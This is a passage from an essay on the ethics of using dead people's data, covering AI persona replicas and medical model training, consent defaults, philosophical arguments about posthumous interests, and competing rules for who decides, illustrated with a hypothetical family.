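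Many of these users found comfort. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and she felt that the replica forgave her, although she knew it was not real. Others worried about depending on their replicas. Someone who refused a replica in a survey might want one after a death, but people who build one might also come to regret it. Rebecca Nolan, whom Beauchemin interviewed, lost her father at 14 and trained a bot on his recordings 15 years later. It sounded exactly like him but invented a camping trip. She used to imagine conversations with him, and she now feels that the bot has taken him out of her head and put him in a computer.

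### A default when nobody recorded a wish

The researcher who ran the Catherine experiment used a simple model to compare two defaults: opt-in, which bars replicating anyone who did not record consent, and opt-out, which allows replicating anyone who did not record a refusal. Recording a wish takes some effort, so people who care only slightly either way stay silent under both rules, and the default decides for them. In the model, opt-in is better if replicating these silent people would do more harm than good to them and those close to them. It also saves effort if more people would refuse than agree, because fewer then need to record a wish.

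The experiment supports opt-in on the second point, since 59% would refuse and 28% would agree. The first point is less certain because nobody has measured how much mourners gain. The researcher assumes that relatives who respect the person will not benefit much from a replica the person did not want. Li and Lan's interviews show that mourners can benefit, at least when they choose to use a replica.

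In practice, most people will record nothing even if they care. Suppose that only one in five people with a clear preference records it, and that the surveys are right about what people want. Out of every 100 people, the two rules would then make these mistakes:

| Use | Willing | Unwilling | Opt-in: willing people left out | Opt-out: unwilling people included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 28 | 59 | 22 | 47 |
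| Research on health records | 75 | 25 | 60 | 20 |

The replica figures come from the Catherine experiment. The health figures come from the American emergency patients and count everyone who did not say they were willing as unwilling. An opt-in rule leads to fewer mistakes for replicas, while an opt-out rule leads to fewer for medical research. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. On these figures, anyone who thinks that using a person's records against their wishes is at least three times as bad as losing a willing person's records would choose opt-in for both.

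The case for opt-out in research also depends on people knowing about the rule and having a way to refuse. The Jordanian answers suggest that most people want the form to offer that choice, which UK Biobank's form did not. The surveys support the default only for medical research, so they do not justify assuming that a patient who never objected would have let a company train a general chatbot on the same records.

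The results give little support for replacing a person's own consent to a replica with their family's. Even when Catherine's parents agreed, more than half of participants found the replica unacceptable. The experiment did not test the most common case, in which a widow or an adult child wants a replica for private use. People might judge that more leniently than a group of friends hiring a company.

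## Arguments over who should decide

Surveys show what most people want, but they do not settle whose decision should count when the dead person, the relatives and the researchers disagree. That depends partly on whether anyone can wrong a person who no longer exists.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

Aristotle reported a popular belief that honour, disgrace and the fate of one's children could still be good or bad for a dead man. Epicurus thought death was nothing to us, because we no longer exist once we are dead. The philosopher Ernest Partridge gave a modern version of Epicurus's argument. As *The interests of the dead* summarizes it, an interest needs someone to hold it, and death removes that person, so no interests remain.

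Joel Feinberg argued that some interests can outlast a person, just as the debts and claims of an estate do. The comparison shows that the law can act for someone who is absent, but because an estate's debts are owed to living creditors, it does not show who suffers when relatives ignore a dead person's wish.

George Pitcher argued that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person while alive. Suppose Helen Marsh wanted her grandchildren never to learn how frightened she had been, and her son's replica of her tells them in 2027. On Pitcher's view, this makes it true that her wish was going to fail, so she was worse off during the years she held it. The disclosure doesn't have to cause anything in the past. Similarly, a letter counts as the last one she wrote only because she wrote no more, but nothing that happens later changes the letter itself.

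The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections. If only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, nothing that happens after Helen's death can change how well her life went. David Velleman argues that how well someone is doing at a given time is a fact about that time alone. Others say that a desire matters only while somebody has it. Derek Parfit answered that this is true of some desires but not others. A wish for coffee this afternoon lapses if you stop wanting coffee, but a wish for your children to be safe does not depend on your being alive to have it.

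T. M. Wilkinson, whose work on organs influenced the biobank debate, also thinks that people have interests that survive them. According to a review of his book *Ethics and the Acquisition of Organs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he protects these interests through a right of personal sovereignty, an idea he takes from Feinberg. In *The ethics of dead participants*, Ursin and Stuifbergen apply his reasoning to access. If a participant did not want drug companies to use her samples while she was alive, her death gives the companies no new claim to the samples.

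This view gives less guidance when the person had no wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* points out that many people never think about donation and so may have no interest either way. Helen plainly had an interest in keeping her fears from her grandchildren, but she may have had no interest in whether her blood pressure readings helped to train a model she had never heard of.

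People who do not believe the dead can be harmed can still support rules that honour their wishes. *Postmortem Privacy* points to the interest that living people have in how others will treat them after death. A patient who expects her hospital to ignore her refusal once she dies may tell her doctor less. But this argument gives little reason to object to a breach that nobody discovers, and families rarely discover that a company has trained a model on a relative's records. The dispute between Feinberg and Partridge therefore matters most for general training. The legal scholar Smolensky adds that existing law honours some wishes of the dead even against the interests of the living, so those interests do not fully explain the law.

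### Interests that fade

A middle position is that the dead have interests, but these weaken over time. Ursin and Stuifbergen suggest that most of a participant's interests fade, although some may remain, and they consider treating samples as common property after about 30 years. American law stops protecting the reputation of the dead much sooner. Rhode Island is unusual in letting people sue over a defamatory obituary, but only if it appears within three months of the death, as Bartholomew (2024) notes in *A Right to Be Left Dead*.

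Pitcher's theory does not support fading, because if a replica thwarts Helen's wish in 2027, an identical replica would thwart it just as much in 2127. Supporters of fading therefore need another reason. One is that people usually care less about the distant future, so their wishes about it are weaker. Another is that circumstances change until nobody can tell what the wish implies. A third is that the relatives who would be hurt also die. The first two reasons can apply to any use of data. The third matters mainly for replicas, and it suggests a limit tied to the lives of those who knew the person rather than a fixed number of years.

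### What relatives and the public can claim

Relatives have three claims, which support different powers. The first is grief. In a case about death-scene photographs, the US Supreme Court held that "Family members have a personal stake in honoring and mourning their dead". Vanessa Bryant relied on similar distress when she sued because deputies had shared photographs of the remains of her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant. But grief can lead relatives to opposite conclusions. Helen's son wants a replica because he is grieving, and her daughter objects for the same reason.

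The second claim is based on the relatives' own privacy. *Privacy law and the dead* argues that survivors should have a privacy claim separate from any made on the dead person's behalf. Helen's daughter could then object to the use of her own messages without showing that she ranks above her stepfather.

The third argument for letting relatives decide is that they knew the person. This makes them good witnesses to what she wanted, but it does not entitle them to replace her wish with their own.

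The public's claim rests on the value of research. John Harris and Antonia Cronin argue that the need for organs should prevail over the wishes of the dead. According to BioEdge's *Ignore wishes of dead if their organs are needed, say British bioethicists*, they reason that autonomy and the law exist to protect people's ability to choose, which the dead no longer have.

Even if they are right about organs, the argument is much weaker for a single medical record. One donor can provide several transplants, whereas one missing record in half a million hardly changes a model. The case for research access becomes strong only when many people refuse, especially if they differ from those who agree. If families from one ethnic group refused far more often, a model might predict that group's illnesses badly. The public has no comparable need for a replica of Helen.

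### How far organ rules carry over

In nearly all countries with transplant programmes, either the dead person or the family can in practice stop an organ donation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wilkinson, in *Individual and family consent to organ and tissue donation*, calls this a double veto and finds two coherent defences of it: that the double veto has the best effects, and that the dead have only a right to refuse, so a family that blocks a donation violates no right of the donor.

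The second defence applies easily to data, since Helen could hardly demand that a company train on her records. But it shows only that a family veto would not wrong her, without explaining why her family should have one. The first defence depends on facts about transplantation, many of which differ for data.

| | Organs | Data | Whose claim the difference strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one refusal | Several patients may miss a transplant | Usually negligible in a large dataset | The person who refused, or a family that objects |
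| Time to decide | Hours or days | Months or years | The recorded wish, because there is time to find it, and an institution that needs time to review |
| Later uses | One, known in advance | Many, some unforeseen | An institution that can keep reviewing them |
| What it reveals | Little about relatives | Relatives' genes, messages and secrets | The family |
| What it can express | Nothing | New statements in the person's name | The recorded wish |
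| Who benefits | Strangers | For a replica, often the relative who asks for it | The recorded wish, or an outside body |

The last difference is who benefits from the decision. A husband who decides about his wife's kidneys will not receive one, so he has little to gain by inventing a wish to donate. A son who wants a replica of his mother both gives permission and benefits most from it.

Doctors' practical reasons for deferring to families mostly don't apply when a hospital trains a model on a dead patient's records, because the hospital already has the medical history and there are no relatives at a bedside. This weakens the practical case for a family veto over health records, but it also means that nobody may tell the hospital about a wish the patient never wrote down.

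### Proposals to donate data

Krutzinna and Floridi observe in *The Ethics of Medical Data Donation* that donating blood or even organs is easy but donating one's medical data is virtually impossible. Krutzinna, Taddeo and Floridi (2019) propose in *Enabling posthumous medical data donation* that people should be able to leave their medical records to science as they can leave their bodies. They give ten arguments for this and identify two main risks, harm to other people and lack of control over the data. Harbinja (2019) makes a legal case for the idea and expects pooled donations to support machine learning.

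A donation scheme could also clarify the position of researchers whose participants die during a study. De Miguel Beriain et al. ask on what legal basis the researchers could continue, since the data would no longer count as personal under the GDPR. An explicit gift would give them an ethical basis for continuing, and a law could make the gift a legal basis as well.

Cunneen and colleagues propose a data donor card and a right to give away or sell one's digital remains. They compare the current situation with the trade in stolen corpses in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A professor in Dublin told his students that the law could not punish them for taking only a body, but that they could be hanged for taking a stocking with it. Parliament responded to the trade with the Anatomy Act of 1832, which gave anatomists a lawful supply of bodies. Most were the unclaimed bodies of the poor,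 so the history is also a reason to be wary of rules that treat silence as permission.

A card with a single box would have the same weakness as broad consent. Helen might tick it thinking of cancer research, without considering that a company could license a model trained on her data to insurers. Van Kempen and colleagues would therefore require an agreement that states the intended use, limits the purpose and protects surviving relatives. A right to sell the data raises a different problem, because people with little money would have the most reason to accept a small payment for uses they could not foresee.

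Cunneen and colleagues also recommend advance data directives, modelled on the instructions people leave about medical treatment, and data trustees to act on them. A directive can set separate terms for hospital records, chatbot histories and voice recordings, and the trustee, who need not be a relative, can interpret it when a new use appears. Together they handle unforeseen uses better than a card, but they take more effort, and few people complete even a simple form. The trustee may also die or lose touch while the data remain in use.

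### Four rules applied to one family

Suppose Helen signed a form allowing medical research on her hospital records after her death but left no instructions about replicas. A company wants to train a disease-prediction model on the hospital's records, and her husband objects to the company making money from them. Her son wants a speaking replica of her built from the family's messages. Her daughter opposes it, and her husband would accept it if it never mentioned his remarriage.

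| Rule | Health model | Persona replica |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded wish is final | Training goes ahead if "medical research" covers a company's model | She recorded nothing, so a default decides |
| The family may veto | Her husband stops it | Her daughter stops it |
| The family decides only where no wish exists | Training goes ahead | Her husband, as highest-ranking relative, allows it on his condition |
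| An independent body decides | Probably goes ahead, with limits on sharing the weights | Might allow a private version without the daughter's messages, or refuse |

**Making the recorded wish final** gives the most weight to surviving interests and produces the most predictable decisions. Its main weakness is that people write instructions without knowing what will happen later, which is a more serious problem for permission than for refusal. If Helen refuses a harmless use, research loses one record, but if she permits a use that later turns out to be harmful, the rule binds her to it when she can no longer withdraw. The rule also needs a default for people who recorded nothing, and the survey evidence supports a default of no for replicas.

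**The family may veto.** The hospital would have to tell families about each project so that they could object, and many families would be hard to find. In the replica case, a veto protects the daughter, but it would also let her destroy a replica that Helen had made herself. Under the principle of mutual consent, the daughter could decline to use the replica without stopping her brother from using it.

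**The family decides only if the person left no wish.** Spitale and Germani attribute a version of this rule to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who ideally want the person's explicit consent before anyone creates a replica, and otherwise at least the next of kin's permission. The rule respects Helen's form and avoids a blanket ban. But it assumes that the next of kin speaks for the family, and here he would approve a replica containing his stepdaughter's messages against her will. If Helen had been a widow and her son her only child, he could have given himself permission.

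**An independent body decides.** A committee can set conditions, hear from both children and reconsider if the use of the data changes. But its members did not know Helen, and a committee that depends on the institution holding the data may seldom refuse a request. No committee could examine every private replica, so for these it would be practical only for settling disputes.

If Helen had written "no replica", her son could not proceed under the first three rules, because a family veto can block a use but cannot authorize one that she refused. Only the fourth rule could let him proceed, and a committee would need a much stronger reason than his grief.

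### Bartholomew's right to be left dead

Bartholomew, an American law professor, thinks the law should treat replicas of the dead and the living differently. He argues that dignity and privacy claims shrink at death, and that existing law already covers outrageous treatment of grieving families and misleading advertisements. The gap, in his view, is in entertainment, where a studio can build a new performance from a dead actor's old ones. He proposes a limited property right with three main features:

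- **Control by the person.** Platforms would have to offer a simple way to delete an account's contents at death, even against the family's wishes. People could also give up the right altogether, leaving anyone free to depict them.
- **A twenty-year term.** This is about one generation. It gives heirs a reason to collect recordings and lets studios finish interrupted films, but it stops estates from controlling a performer's image for longer.
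- **Prior commercial use.** Only people who had exploited their persona commercially while alive would have the right. Everyone else's would enter the public domain at death.

The deletion rule would let Helen keep her chatbot history from both the company and her son, as an author may burn an unpublished manuscript. Like Haneman's right of deletion, it would not cover data on relatives' phones, and it would protect her only if she used it.

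The prior-use rule would give a retired school secretary less protection than the NO FAKES bill. A stranger could publish a talking version of her the day after her funeral, and her family would have to show that it was outrageous. A cheerful, harmless-looking video would probably not qualify, although many relatives would hate it. Bartholomew accepts that some people would dislike such uses but thinks their objections lose most of their force at death. Anyone who agrees with Feinberg will think Bartholomew gives up too much protection for the dead.

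He defends the rule partly because it leaves room for AI research, and compares training on dead people's faces and voices to using cadavers in medicine. The comparison fits general training better than replicas, because an anatomy student learns from a body without making it speak. Even for training it is incomplete, because medical schools now rely partly on people who chose to donate their bodies, while his rule would not require asking anyone.

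### Relational authority

Bartholomew's rules mostly fix who has control at the moment of death. Shi and DiFranzo argue that control should be open to challenge for as long as a replica exists. Under what they call relational authority, the right to create, change, share or end a replica depends on the person represented, the people whose records went into it, the company that runs it and the people who encounter it. No one person holds this right, and it changes as the replica does.

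*His Name, Their Judgment* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI personas that give advice as a dead expert, illustrates why one permission may not be enough. A developer can keep the expert's name but replace the model, tools and sources, which changes the advice users get from what appears to be the same person.

Shi and DiFranzo propose that each service keep a record of who made the replica, whether the person took part and what gives the maker the right to use the material. Anyone whose data the replica contains, or who has a family role or direct exposure to it, could ask for a review but would not have an automatic veto. The company would have to preserve the disputed material, state the current basis for the replica and explain its decision.

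For Helen's daughter, this would be a clear improvement on a general complaint form. The company could remove her messages or pause the voice without destroying everything her brother had made. The proposal would also help people not covered by next-of-kin rules. Spitale and Germani give the example of a domestic abuse survivor who comes across an AI version of the abuser.

The proposal's weakness is that it sets out who must get a hearing but not who should win. If Helen's son and daughter both have standing and neither has her permission, the company decides, and it has a conflict of interest because the son is its paying customer. An outside tribunal could remove that conflict, but it would still need a rule for cases where the dead person had not said what they wanted. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that nobody has tested how their controls would work in practice. The controls would also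 not affect a replica on the son's own computer.
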